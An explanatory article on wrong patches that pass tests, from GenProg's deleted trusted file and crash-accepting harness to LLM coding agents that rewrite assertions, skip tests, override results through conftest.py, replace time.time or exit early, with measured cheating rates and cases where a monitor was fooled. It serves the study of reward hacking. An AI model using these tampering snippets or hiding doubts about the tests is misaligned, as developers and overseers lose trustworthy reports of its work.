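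When the instructions described the methods, almost all the solutions that passed the ordinary tests were hacks, and most of the hacks were early exits. During training, the pass rate rose on the ordinary tests but stayed near zero on the strict check. Telling the models not to cheat delayed the hacking and made it somewhat less common, but did not prevent it.

In a second experiment, the models learned about the methods from documents earlier in training rather than from the instructions. Two of the four models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, again came to rely mainly on early exits. A third mainly changed the test report, and the fourth adopted early exits later and less often. After training, the Gemma model's entire solution was usually `os._exit(0)`.

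These rates come from conditions that favoured cheating. The problems were hard for models of this size, so legitimate attempts rarely earned a reward, and the researchers had deliberately exposed the models to the cheating methods. Conditions were similar for GenProg when its search space contained no correct patch and an early exit was enough to pass the tests.

More capable models sometimes copied the early exit from examples. Hu and colleagues gave them three, five or ten of the trained Gemma model's passing solutions to other problems as reference material. Depending on the number of examples, confirmed hacks made up 15% to 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, 15% to 19% of Claude Opus 4.7's, 8% to 12% of Claude Opus 5's and less than 1% of GPT-5.5's. The models generally copied changes to the test report more readily than early exits. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because a file that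 configures the tests looks like something a project might need, while a bare exit call has no visible connection to the problem.

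## Patches that interfere with the test harness or the expected-output files

A patch can make the program exit before a check runs. It can also change the check itself, for example by deleting the expected-output file or replacing the function that measures running time. The harness then reports a pass even though the program has not passed the test the developer wrote.

A test harness compares the program's result for each test input with a stored answer. That answer should equal the intended result, which the harness cannot access. A failing test can therefore start to pass because the program improved or because the stored answer changed. Repair tools assume that the stored answer stays fixed.

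### What a patched program can reach

A patched program can interfere with its own tests if it has access to the harness or to the harness's files or process, as it often does in ordinary test setups. The program usually runs under the same user account as the harness, so it can delete any file that the harness can. In many unit tests, the program and the test share a process, so the program can also replace functions that the test calls.

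GenProg never writes new code, so a variant of a C program can delete a file only if the original already contained a statement that deletes files. The tool's creators later applied the same method to assembly code. In *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010) point out that these finer edits can repair a function call with its arguments in the wrong order, which whole-statement edits cannot. Such an edit could also pass the wrong file name to a call that deletes a temporary file.

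The assembly edits had no safety checks. Schulte and colleagues warned that a variant could run arbitrary code on the test machine, so they ran the variants in a virtual machine. Some variants did not stop when sent the standard termination signals. The researchers also excluded two programs used in the earlier GenProg experiments because the test setup did not isolate badly behaved variants well enough.

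### How a missing file can match an empty output

In his 2013 talk, Weimer described a test that compared the program's output, in `your-output.txt`, with the right answer in `trusted-output.txt`. GenProg's repair deleted the trusted file and printed nothing. His slide gives only this outline, but a short script shows how such a test can pass:

```sh
./gcd 1071 1029 > your-output.txt
if [ "$(cat your-output.txt)" = "$(cat trusted-output.txt)" ]; then
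    echo pass
fi
```

The command `cat` prints the contents of a file, and the script compares the two results as text. Normally the trusted file contains 21. With the bad patch, the test goes as follows:

1. The shell creates an empty `your-output.txt` and starts the program.
2. The program deletes `trusted-output.txt` and ends without printing anything.
3. The first `cat` reads an empty file, so the text on the left is empty.
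4. The second `cat` cannot find its file. It sends an error message to a separate error stream, which the comparison ignores, so the text on the right is empty too.
5. The two texts are equal, and the script reports a pass.

Both parts of the patch are necessary. If the program deleted the file but still printed 21, the script would compare 21 with nothing and report a failure.

Other ways of writing the comparison behave differently. The standard tool `diff` prints the differences between two files and exits with code 0 if there are none. If one file is missing, it prints only an error message, again to the error stream, and exits with code 2. The table shows the results of three comparisons when the trusted file is missing.

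| The test passes if … | Program prints nothing | Program prints 21 | Program prints 1029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two texts are equal | pass | fail | fail |
| `diff` prints no differences | pass | pass | pass |
| `diff` ends with exit code zero | fail | fail | fail |

Only the last comparison is safe from this patch. A developer would have had little reason to prefer it, because all three give the same results as long as the file exists.

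The damage can also spread from one candidate to the others. Suppose GenProg tests the 40 variants of a generation one after another in the same directory, and the fifth one deletes the file. Unless the harness restores it, the file is missing for the remaining 35 variants and all later generations. Under the first comparison in the table, any variant that prints nothing then passes this test, even if its code never touches a file. A correct repair fails the test, so the fitness score starts to favour programs that print nothing over working ones.

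GenProg's minimisation step could then hide the cause. Once the file is gone, the patch can pass without the edit that deleted it, so minimisation would drop that edit and keep the one that stops the program from producing output. Anyone who restored the file and reran the tests would see the final patch fail, but couldn't tell from the patch why it had passed before.

### PHP, which ran its own test script

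GenProg's published results included 196 patches for 28 of the 44 PHP defects in its benchmark. Qi and colleagues found that only 29 of these patches, for 5 defects, gave the right output on the tests. The other 167 PHP patches and 137 libtiff patches make up all 304 of GenProg's implausible patches.

PHP's developers had written the script that runs its tests in PHP itself. GenProg's harness ran that script with the patched version of PHP:

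```sh
./sapi/cli/php ../php-helper.php -p ./sapi/cli/php -q <test file>
```

The first `./sapi/cli/php` is the patched PHP interpreter. It runs the developers' script, `php-helper.php`, which starts the patched interpreter again to run the test. A patch that broke PHP could therefore also break the script meant to detect the failure.

The harness, a C program, then decided whether to accept the patch:

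```c
int res = system(buffer) >> 8;
if (res == 0) { /* accept patch */ }
```

Here `buffer` holds the command above, and `system` runs it and returns a number describing how it ended. On Linux, the upper eight bits of this 16-bit number hold the exit code. If a signal killed the process, the lowest seven bits hold the signal's number. The bit in between records whether the operating system saved a core dump, which is a copy of the process's memory. The operator `>> 8` shifts the number right by eight bits, which divides it by 256 and drops the remainder.

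Shifting the return value of `system` right by eight bits works for a script that ends normally. If the script finds a failure and ends with exit code 1, `system` returns 256, which shifts to 1, so the harness rejects the patch. But a program that accesses memory illegally is killed by signal 11, a segmentation fault. Its exit-code bits are all zero, and the shift discards the only bits that record the crash, leaving 0.

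| How the command ended | `system` returns | After the shift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0 | 0 | 0 | accept |
| Exit code 1 | 256 | 1 | reject |
| Killed by signal 11, no core dump | 11 | 0 | accept |
| Killed by signal 11, with core dump | 128 + 11 = 139 | 0 | accept |
| Killed by signal 11, reported by a shell | 139 × 256 = 35,584 | 139 | reject |

The last row arises because `system` starts a shell, which then runs the PHP command. Some shells replace themselves with the command, so the harness receives the signal number. Others wait for the command to die and then exit normally with code 139, the conventional way for a shell to report signal 11, and the harness would then have rejected the patch. Whether the faulty line of C accepts every crash or does no harm can therefore depend on the machine.

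On at least some of GenProg's machines, the test setup counted crashes as passes. Weimer described a GenProg repair that made PHP "always segfault", and he blamed its passing on a mismatch in bit shifting between PHP's harness and GenProg's wrapper around it. A random search can easily find such a repair because there are many ways to crash an interpreter and the same crash passes every test. The C code that Qi and colleagues print is from GenProg's harness. Neither PHP's harness nor GenProg's wrapper looks wrong until the program under repair crashes.

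A patch could also pass without crashing. Qi and colleagues note that the patched interpreter could make the test script exit with code zero even though a test had failed. For example, if a patch made PHP treat any two strings as equal, a script that compares the program's output with the right answer would find no difference. An interpreter that exited with code zero as soon as it started would also pass, without running any tests. Qi and colleagues do not report how many of the 167 wrong patches caused crashes and how many caused false reports of success.

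By the time Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the benchmark's developers had corrected the fault that accepted crashes, but the harness still ran the tests with the patched PHP, so false reports remained possible. The extended tool AE had a similar problem. Only 7 of its 22 PHP patches gave the right output.

Weimer's team had added a "sanity check" to GenProg, which confirmed that the original program compiled, passed the tests it was expected to pass and failed the tests it was expected to fail. The check caught many mistakes in experiment setup. It would not have caught the missing-file problem or the PHP fault, because the unpatched program leaves the files alone and doesn't crash. Weimer suggested asking, for every test, whether a program that always crashes could pass it, which addresses the PHP fault.

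### Side effects of mutated programs

Most interference by mutated programs did nothing to help them pass. Weimer listed several programs that GenProg had created by accident:

- Some killed the parent shell, the process that had started them.
- Some kept allocating memory until Linux began killing processes to free some, and the process it killed could be GenProg.
- Some sent the developers so many emails that Amazon, whose cloud servers ran the experiments, warned the team that it looked like a spammer.

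Interference can also happen before any test starts. Some language interpreters and compilers use a newly built copy of themselves to finish their own build, so a bad patch takes effect during compilation. Weimer's team had expected infinite loops in the tests and found them during compilation as well.

These accidents and the "always segfault" repair both occur because the search makes arbitrary changes, a few of which affect something outside the program. When a change kills the shell, the run is lost and somebody has to restart it. GenProg keeps variants that pass the tests, so the accidents that end up in published patches are those that happen to produce a pass.

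### How agents change tests

A repair agent built on a language model does not depend on accidents. It can open the test file, see which check fails and rewrite it. If an agent's gcd program wrongly returned 1029 for 1071 and 1029, any of these changes would make the test pass:

```python
assert gcd(1071, 1029) == 1029    # was: == 21
assert gcd(1071, 1029) > 0        # any positive number will do

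@pytest.mark.skip                 # pytest no longer runs the test
def test_gcd(): ...
```

The agent can also override a test's result without editing the test file. Pytest automatically loads a configuration file called `conftest.py`, and code in that file can change a test's outcome before pytest reports it. The models in the reward-hacking experiments described earlier altered their test reports this way.

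To measure how often agents do such things, researchers need tasks where an honest attempt cannot pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built them by changing the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task description. They made two versions of each task:

- In a **one-off** task, one expected value is wrong. A test for gcd(1071,1029) might require 22 instead of 21.
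- In a **conflicting** task, the tests contradict each other. They might require gcd(1071,1029) to be 21 and also 22.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. The final benchmark has 349 tasks of each kind from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each kind from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-competition problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that the developers' correct fix and an empty patch both failed the new tests. The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to 10 submissions. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was inconsistent with the description. Zhong and colleagues therefore count every pass as cheating.

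GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the self-contained LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks into four categories, using Claude Opus 4 to read the transcripts.

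| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Modifying tests | Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion in a scikit-learn test |
| Overloading comparisons | GPT-5 made an error code that counts as equal to any string |
| Recording extra state | Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted calls and gave a different answer on the second one |
| Special-casing | GPT-4.1 checked for a method name used in the test and returned the expected string |

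The first two methods interfere with the check, although overloading the comparison leaves the test file unchanged. The other two only change what the program returns.

An agent can pass a one-off test by special-casing the tested input, but this doesn't work on the conflicting tasks because an ordinary function cannot return both 21 and 22 for the same input. The agent has to edit the test, tamper with the comparison or find some way to tell the two checks apart. OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing on the one-off tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheating runs. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests on both kinds of task, and did so in more than 79% of their cheating runs on the conflicting ones.

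On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, which are small problems, replacing a looser prompt with a strict one reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. Agents also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, so inability to solve the tasks does not seem to be the main cause.

Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the task was to stop using outdated option names in Django, a web framework, but the altered test gave preference to an outdated name. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to satisfy the test, and the monitor accepted its justification that the code was for backward compatibility.

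### Altered evaluators in METR's tests

Agents have also interfered with checks on tasks that were possible. Zhong and colleagues cite *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 report by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. METR found that o3 and other models cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one case, a model replaced the function that the scoring program used to read the time.

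A task that rewards fast code needs a clock. The scorer reads it before and after running the submission and takes the difference. If both run in the same Python process, the submission can replace the clock:

```python
import time
time.time = lambda: 0.0     # the clock always reads zero
```

If the scorer loads this code before it starts timing, both readings are zero and the submission appears to take no time. The result can still be correct, so checking the output would not reveal the trick.

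A later replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, ran o3 ten times on one of METR's tasks, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. A second model judged that o3 cheated in all ten runs. But o3's visible comments are about skipping the training that the script was supposed to do, and in one of them it calls real training "unnecessary for scoring". The replication therefore supports METR's finding that o3 cheated on this task, but not that it altered the scorer.

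### Measurements from 2026

Later models still cheat on impossible tasks, though the rates vary widely. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 short Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the description. One task was to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the description and not to modify the test file, but also told them that a task counted as accepted once all the tests passed.

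GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. These rates include special-casing as well as test edits. The three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time.

Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the description takes priority if a test contradicts it. None of the seven models they tried cheated in any of 280 further runs. This suggests that the models had read the original instructions as putting the tests first, at least in part. The result is also better than the strict prompt achieved with GPT-5 on SWE-bench, but the tasks here were far smaller and the models newer.

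Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used nine hard competition problems with naturally faulty tests. In most of them, the problem accepts any of several answers, but the checker accepts only one. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or changed a test file. Three of the models that Ozer and Nti tested also appear in Gomez's baseline runs, which had no rule against either method:

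| Model | Ozer and Nti | Gomez |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 0% |

The kind of fault is probably the main reason for the gap. In Ozer and Nti's tasks, the contradiction is easy to spot in a file of five tests, and an agent can get past it with one extra branch. In Gomez's problems, an agent has to solve a hard problem and then work out that the checker is wrong, and some of the faults are only in hidden tests. A cheating rate from either study is weak evidence of how the same model would behave on a different kind of faulty test.

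Gomez also counted test edits separately from hardcoded answers. In 360 baseline runs, the eight models that went through the full experiment hardcoded answers 50 times and changed a test file 35 times. A written policy that banned both reduced hardcoding to 12 runs, but test edits only to 23. The choice of tools may also matter, since the three OpenAI models, which had no text editor and changed files through other tools, made only 1 of the 95 test-file edits across the study's four main conditions.

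*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that, during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a model tampered with a test's oracle in 3.7% of attempts and with the evaluation harness in 8.3%. These attempts passed 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with 60% for all attempts. Alibaba's Qwen Team attributes the lower pass rates to its precautions against known loopholes, but the model may also have tampered mostly when it could not solve the task. These figures cannot separate the two explanations.

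Rates can also change quickly between versions of a model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) checked passing solutions for rule violations on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. It found violations in 36 of 49 passes by Claude Fable 5, but in only 4 of 36 by Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in 71 of 104 passes and GPT-6 Astra in none of 96. The counts do not separate test edits from other violations, so they give only an upper limit on how many passes involved editing a test.

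### When changing a test is legitimate

An edited test file is weak evidence of cheating by itself. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps of programming work, and they edited test files in 445 of them. The tasks had asked for new tests. To look for tampering, the study used narrower signs:

- the agent removed assertions from an existing test file;
- it added a marker that skips a test;
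- its own version of the project passed, but the original tests failed on its code.

The third sign is the most informative because it shows that the edit affected the result, though not whether the edit was justified. If the original test was wrong, a correct program fails it, and changing the test is the right repair. Developers had often done so in the Java builds that Ginelli and colleagues studied.

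The scikit-learn test that Claude Sonnet 3.7 edited had been altered to require two references to the same Python class to be different objects. The model reversed the assertion and correctly explained in a comment that there is only one copy of a class, which in effect restored the correct test. Zhong and colleagues count the edit as cheating because the model had been told not to modify the tests and to stop if one was wrong. Disobeying that instruction is a real problem for a developer, since an agent that rewrites tests when it is right can also do so when it is wrong. But a cheating rate on one-off tasks doesn't measure how often the programs are wrong, because an agent that corrects the test may leave the program working, while one that special-cases the false answer leaves a fault in it.

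Some of ImpossibleBench's test files also had defects its creators had not intended. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the benchmark to study the effects of training, found files that did not compile, used undefined names or depended on a missing file. It excluded 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones for this reason. An agent may have to fix such a file before any test in it can run, so some of the edits in the original results may have begun as ordinary repairs.

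Gomez could separate these cases by using independent checks of whether each solution was correct. The solution was correct in 70 of the 95 runs with an edited test file. In most of these 70 runs, the agent had solved the problem and then changed a test setup known to be faulty. Gomez still counts the edits as reward hacking, because the agent changed its own assessment without permission.

Agents that find a faulty test can also report it, but few did so unprompted. Agents expressed concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of Gomez's 1,800 runs on the faulty problems, but in the submitted answer in only 12%. A developer who reads only the final answer would usually not learn of the agent's doubts.

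## The sorting and deleted-file stories, from a 2013 talk to the lists of specification gaming

GenProg's two best-known wrong repairs are the sorting program that printed nothing and the program that deleted the file containing the right answer. Writers on AI safety often use them as examples of *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the stated objective literally without achieving what its author intended. Both stories come from a few lines on two slides from a 2013 talk. Later writers added some details and dropped others, and one popular version leaves out GenProg entirely.

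### The 2013 talk

Weimer told both stories in his keynote at the 2013 Symposium on Search Based Software Engineering, in a section on lessons learned from GenProg. The sorting story is about a trial of GenProg by MIT Lincoln Labs. The tests required that "the output of sort is in sorted order", and GenProg's fix was to "always output the empty set". According to the slide's last line, more tests led to a better repair.

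The next slide is about "binary / assembly repairs", which fix compiled programs or assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. The tests compared `your-output.txt` with `trusted-output.txt`, and GenProg's fix was to "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing".

The slides give no dates, number of runs or name for either program. The phrases in quotation marks are Weimer's summaries of the tests and repairs, not code. Weimer was closer to the deleted-file story, because he had helped develop the assembly version of GenProg. The sorting trial belonged to Lincoln Labs, so he may have been passing on what they told him.

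The conference proceedings contain neither story. Weimer's printed text is a short abstract followed by references, three pages in all, in which he promises a "frank discussion of mistakes made" only if time permits. He later moved to the University of Michigan, where the slides for the *Automated Program Repair* lecture repeat both stories in the same words, with no further detail.

### The 2018 collection

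The stories reached a wider audience through Lehman and colleagues, who collected anecdotes that researchers in digital evolution had until then mostly told each other. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The co-authors include Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and Eric Schulte, who together wrote the 2010 paper on repairing assembly code, so some of them had direct knowledge of GenProg.

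Lehman and colleagues call the collection first-hand and fact-checked. Their account of compiling it covers how they gathered and chose the stories, but not how they checked them. They also set out to publish "greatest hits", which favours striking stories over typical ones.

Their version of the sorting story closely follows the slide, but they add that the original program sometimes failed to sort correctly and that GenProg "short-circuited" it so that it always returned an empty list. This suggests that the patched program skipped its normal work, whereas the slide describes only the result.

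The file story changed more. In the 2018 version, the fitness function rewarded programs for producing output close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, and because of how the researchers had written the test, it and all its peers then received perfect scores.

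The two versions differ in at least three ways:

- The slide mentions one trusted file, while Lehman and colleagues have the candidate delete all the target files.
- On the slide, the repaired program prints nothing. Lehman and colleagues don't mention what the programs printed.
- On the slide, deleting the file is part of GenProg's fix. In the 2018 version, one candidate's deletion also changes the scores of the others.

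These differences affect how the test could have worked. If it compared the contents of the two files as text, a missing file would match only an empty output, and a peer that printed anything would fail. If the peers passed regardless of what they printed, the test probably measured the differences reported by a tool such as `diff`, and found none because one file was missing. That would fit a score based on closeness to the target, but then the program could have printed anything and still passed. Both versions could still be accurate if all the peers happened to print nothing, or if the team ran into the problem more than once.

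Natural selection also plays little part in the 2018 version. Selection spreads a trait that helps its carriers more than their rivals, but deleting a shared file helps every candidate that runs afterwards, so the candidate that deleted it would have had no advantage over them. A single accidental deletion was enough, and GenProg did not have to develop the behaviour over many generations.

### The two references

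Lehman and colleagues cite Weimer's talk (reference 72) for the sorting story, but the entry gives the three printed pages, which don't contain the story. They cite the 2010 paper by Schulte and colleagues (reference 73) for the file story, but that paper doesn't mention a deleted file. Its fitness score is a weighted count of the tests that a program passes, not a measure of how close the output is to a target.

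The 2010 paper warns about variants running arbitrary code, but it doesn't record the incident. Schulte and colleagues acknowledge that a repair could damage behaviour that the tests don't protect, but say this "has not been a problem in practice". Lehman and colleagues kept both stories almost word for word in the 2020 journal version, where the same two references are numbered 145 and 122.

The deletion may have happened in a different project. The research group squaresLab, whose website links to GenProg's released data, lists a 2013 study on repairing assembly code and binaries in embedded systems. That study matches the slide's "binary / assembly repairs" slightly better than the 2010 paper, which covered assembly code and Java bytecode. Neither version of the story names a project, so this is only a possible lead.

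### Krakovna's list

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, combined several earlier lists of such cases into one in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). She posted it on 2 April 2018, within weeks of the first version of the Lehman paper, with about 30 examples and invited readers to submit more. Two years later, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put the total at around 60.

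A later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has entries up to 2021, including one for each GenProg story. Both entries cite Weimer's 2013 talk as the original source and credit Lehman and colleagues for passing it on. The entry on files also credits James Koppel, a researcher on programming tools, without explaining what he contributed. For the file story, the list's citation is better than the one in the Lehman paper, because the story does appear in Weimer's slides.

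A copying error suggests that somebody went back to those slides. The list quotes the test as "compare youroutput.txt to trustedoutput.txt", without hyphens, but quotes the fix as "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing", with one. On the slide, both file names in the test break across lines at their hyphens, while the name in the fix does not. The hyphens probably disappeared when someone copied the text and rejoined the broken lines. The quoted phrases also don't appear in the Lehman paper or the printed abstract.

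The list has its own summary above each quotation. In the sorting entry, GenProg "made it output an empty list", which matches the slide. In the other entry, GenProg "learns to delete the target output files", which is misleading because GenProg doesn't train a model to do a task and starts afresh on each program. In the 2018 version of the story, a single deletion was enough to produce all the perfect scores.

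### Popular versions

Boing Boing picked eight examples from Krakovna's list, including the deleted-file story but not the sorting one. It copied the deleted-file entry, including its missing hyphens. The article introduces the examples by explaining how people train machine learning systems on data, which is not how GenProg works.

Science writer Janelle Shane's 2018 AI Weirdness post *When algorithms surprise us* retold both stories from the Lehman paper without mentioning GenProg or program repair. In Shane's version, an algorithm that was supposed to sort a list "learned to delete the list". In the original story, GenProg was editing a sorting program, not sorting a list itself. Deleting a list also suggests destroying the data, but the slide describes only empty output, so the input may have survived.

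In Shane's version, the other algorithm "found where the answers were stored and deleted them". This implies a search for the answers, but neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues describe one.

Some retellings drifted less. On 30 March 2018, Adrian Colyer summarised Lehman and colleagues on his blog and kept the detail that the sorting program was "always returning an empty list". Wikipedia has used the word "truncated" for the sorting story, which is vaguer because a truncated list can still contain some of its elements. Such a list would be a different wrong answer, although it too would pass a test of order if the remaining numbers were sorted.

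| Version | Sorting story | File story |
|---|---|---|
| Weimer, slides | "always output the empty set" | "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing" |
| Lehman and colleagues | The program always returned an empty list | One candidate deleted all the target files, and its peers also got perfect scores |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | GenProg made the program output an empty list | GenProg "learns to delete" the files and makes the program output nothing |
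| AI Weirdness | An algorithm "learned to delete the list" | An algorithm "found where the answers were stored" and deleted them |
| Boing Boing | Not included | Same text as Krakovna's list |

### What GenProg's edits could have produced

GenProg could easily have produced the empty sort. Suppose the sorting program ends by printing its results:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    printf("%d ", a[i]);
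```

Deleting this loop takes one edit, and the program then prints nothing for any input. If the tests check only that the output is in order, the empty output passes them all and the search stops.

Under the 2009 settings, a statement that also runs in passing tests has a 0.06% chance of changing in any one variant, and a third of changes are deletions, so the chance of deleting the loop is 0.02%. A full run creates up to 400 variants, so the chance that at least one loses the loop is about 8% in one run and about 55% over ten.

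This estimate ignores crossover and selection, and Lincoln Labs may have used other settings, including the one that leaves such statements alone. But it counts only one of several ways to empty the output, and the events in the story could have happened without unusual luck.

The deleted file is harder to explain. Because GenProg reuses existing code, the program would have had to already contain a statement that deletes files, or at least the instructions for one. In the assembly version, Schulte and colleagues normally copied, deleted or swapped whole instructions. They also tried changing the values inside instructions, but this rarely helped.

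The program would also have needed the name of the right file. The test script contains the name `trusted-output.txt`, but the program under test normally has no reason to. There are several ways it could have deleted the file anyway:

- The test might have passed the file's name to the program as an argument.
- The program might have had a routine for clearing out a directory, and an edit made it run in the wrong one. This would fit the version in which all the target files disappeared.
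- A variant might have corrupted its own memory and jumped to code that it would not normally run. Schulte and colleagues report that errors of this general kind, known as stack smashing, were common.

Neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues explain which of these happened, if any. The deletion was possible, but the published descriptions leave out the step that would make it easy to reproduce. In any case, GenProg doesn't read the test script or look for the answers when it makes its edits.

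### Gaming the objective or tampering with it

Krakovna distinguishes two ways an AI system can earn a reward it should not get. In *reward gaming*, the designer chose the wrong reward. Her example is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. In *reward tampering*, the designer implemented the reward incorrectly, or the reward is part of an environment that the system can change. Her example is an agent that triggered a bug in the game Q*bert and collected close to a million points.

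A repair tool's reward is the test result. The empty sort is a clear case of gaming because the rule was that the output must be in order, and an empty output satisfies it. The patch would pass even a flawless implementation of that rule.

Deleting the file is closer to tampering. The test soundly required the program's output to match the trusted output. It failed because the program could delete the trusted file and the test treated the missing file as a match. A more complete description of the right output would fix the sorting test, but it would not protect the file.

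Krakovna and colleagues note that designers usually assume a system cannot affect its task specification. They say this holds in a sandboxed simulator but not in the real world, where the specification might be a reward function stored on a computer. The trusted file was a specification of this kind. Their use of "specification gaming" also includes tampering, so the file story still belongs on the list.

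Krakovna also distinguished exploiting a bug from a stricter kind of tampering, in which an agent gains control of the channel that delivers its reward. When the list had about 50 examples, she wrote that there were no real cases of such tampering yet, probably because agents were not capable enough.

The file story falls somewhere between the two. The program deleted the file used to check its output, which goes further than finding a bug in a game. But it could not set its own score, and it passed only because of how the test handled a missing file.

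Lehman and colleagues put both stories under "misspecified fitness functions". They had a separate category for experiments in which evolution exploited bugs in software or hardware, and the file story would fit at least as well there by Krakovna's distinction. The tampering is also harder to attribute in the 2018 version, because one variant deleted the files, other variants got perfect scores without touching them, and GenProg only generated the variants and recorded their scores.

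### How far to trust the stories

Weimer's slides, the Lehman paper, Krakovna's list and the 2010 assembly paper include no patch, test script or log for either story. The data listed by squaresLab include some sorting programs, but those come from a study of how well software tolerates random changes. In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues, Weimer, Forrest and colleagues discuss incomplete tests and deleted functionality but tell neither story in the main text. The retrospective is only a few pages long, so this omission means little.

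Lincoln Labs may still have records. Another place to look is the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Generic and Automated Runtime Program Repair* (2012), the final report on a University of Virginia project.

Having the patches can greatly change the account of what happened, as it did when Qi and colleagues checked GenProg's published repairs. Someone with the sorting patch could check whether GenProg deleted the printing code or exited early, and whether it accepted the result as a final repair. Someone with the test script from the file story could check whether the peers had to print nothing.

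Weimer's testimony is still fairly strong evidence. He helped create GenProg, and he told specialists in his own field about failures that made it look bad, five years before the lists made the stories famous. Two other stories from the same part of the talk are well supported. His account of the loss of POST matches the 2009 paper on the main facts, and GenProg's harness code could indeed accept a crash as a pass. This doesn't confirm the sorting or file stories, but it is a good reason to take them seriously.

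The many retellings add much less evidence. The Lehman paper provides some further support because Forrest and Schulte are also among its authors, and the extra details about the deleted files presumably came from one of the three GenProg researchers. The other versions come from the talk, the Lehman paper or both. Krakovna has described her work on the list as putting examples into a common format, shortening some summaries and deciding whether each example fits the definition. This editing is useful, but it isn't a separate check that the events happened.

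The main point of the sorting story is probably true, even though Weimer may have heard it second-hand. One ordinary edit can produce the result, and the check he described would certainly accept it. Something like the file story probably happened too, since researchers who worked on the assembly version put their names to it. But the number of files, the output of the other programs and the project involved are uncertain.

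Both stories work well as illustrations because anyone can verify that an empty list passes a test of order, or write a script that treats a missing file as a match. They don't show how often GenProg did these things, because Weimer gave no number of runs and Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes for being surprising. They also don't show that GenProg understood its tests or set out to defeat them. Someone who needs a documented case can use the libtiff patches that passed on their exit codes or the PHP patches that ran their own test script, since Qi and colleagues had both the patches and the tests.

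## How reviewers classify wrong patches, and how often each form appears

To measure how common repairs like the emptied sort and the deleted file are, reviewers have to collect a tool's test-passing patches, decide which are wrong, and classify the wrong ones by form. The last two steps take judgment, and reviewers sometimes disagree.

### How a reviewer judges a patch

Reviewers usually start by comparing the patch with the developers' fix. They then work out from the code where the two would behave differently, and look for an input that shows the difference. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu give an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

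A point in SymPy's `Point2D` class must have real coordinates, so the code raises an error if either coordinate has an imaginary part. A user reported that the ordinary point (1, 2) also caused this error when SymPy's automatic evaluation was switched off. The developers corrected the check, while an agent called CodeStory put the old check inside an `if`. In simplified form:

```python
# developers' fix
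for c in coords:
    if c.is_number and im(c).is_zero is False:
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")

# agent's patch
if evaluate:
    for c in coords:
        if c.is_number and im(c):
            raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

The two patches look like alternative ways to stop a false alarm. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to look up `im`, which returns the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, `im` returns a value that Python treats as true even for real numbers. The developers' version explicitly tests whether the imaginary part is non-zero. The agent's version skips the check whenever evaluation is off.

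A point that really has an imaginary coordinate should therefore expose the difference. With evaluation off, `Point2D(I, 1)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit, raises the error under the developers' fix, but the agent's patch lets SymPy create the invalid point. The original program rejected such points, so the patch broke a check that used to work.

If a reviewer finds an input that shows a patch is wrong, anyone can reproduce the result instead of relying on the reviewer's opinion of the code, and developers can add the input to the test suite. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may not have thought of the right input.

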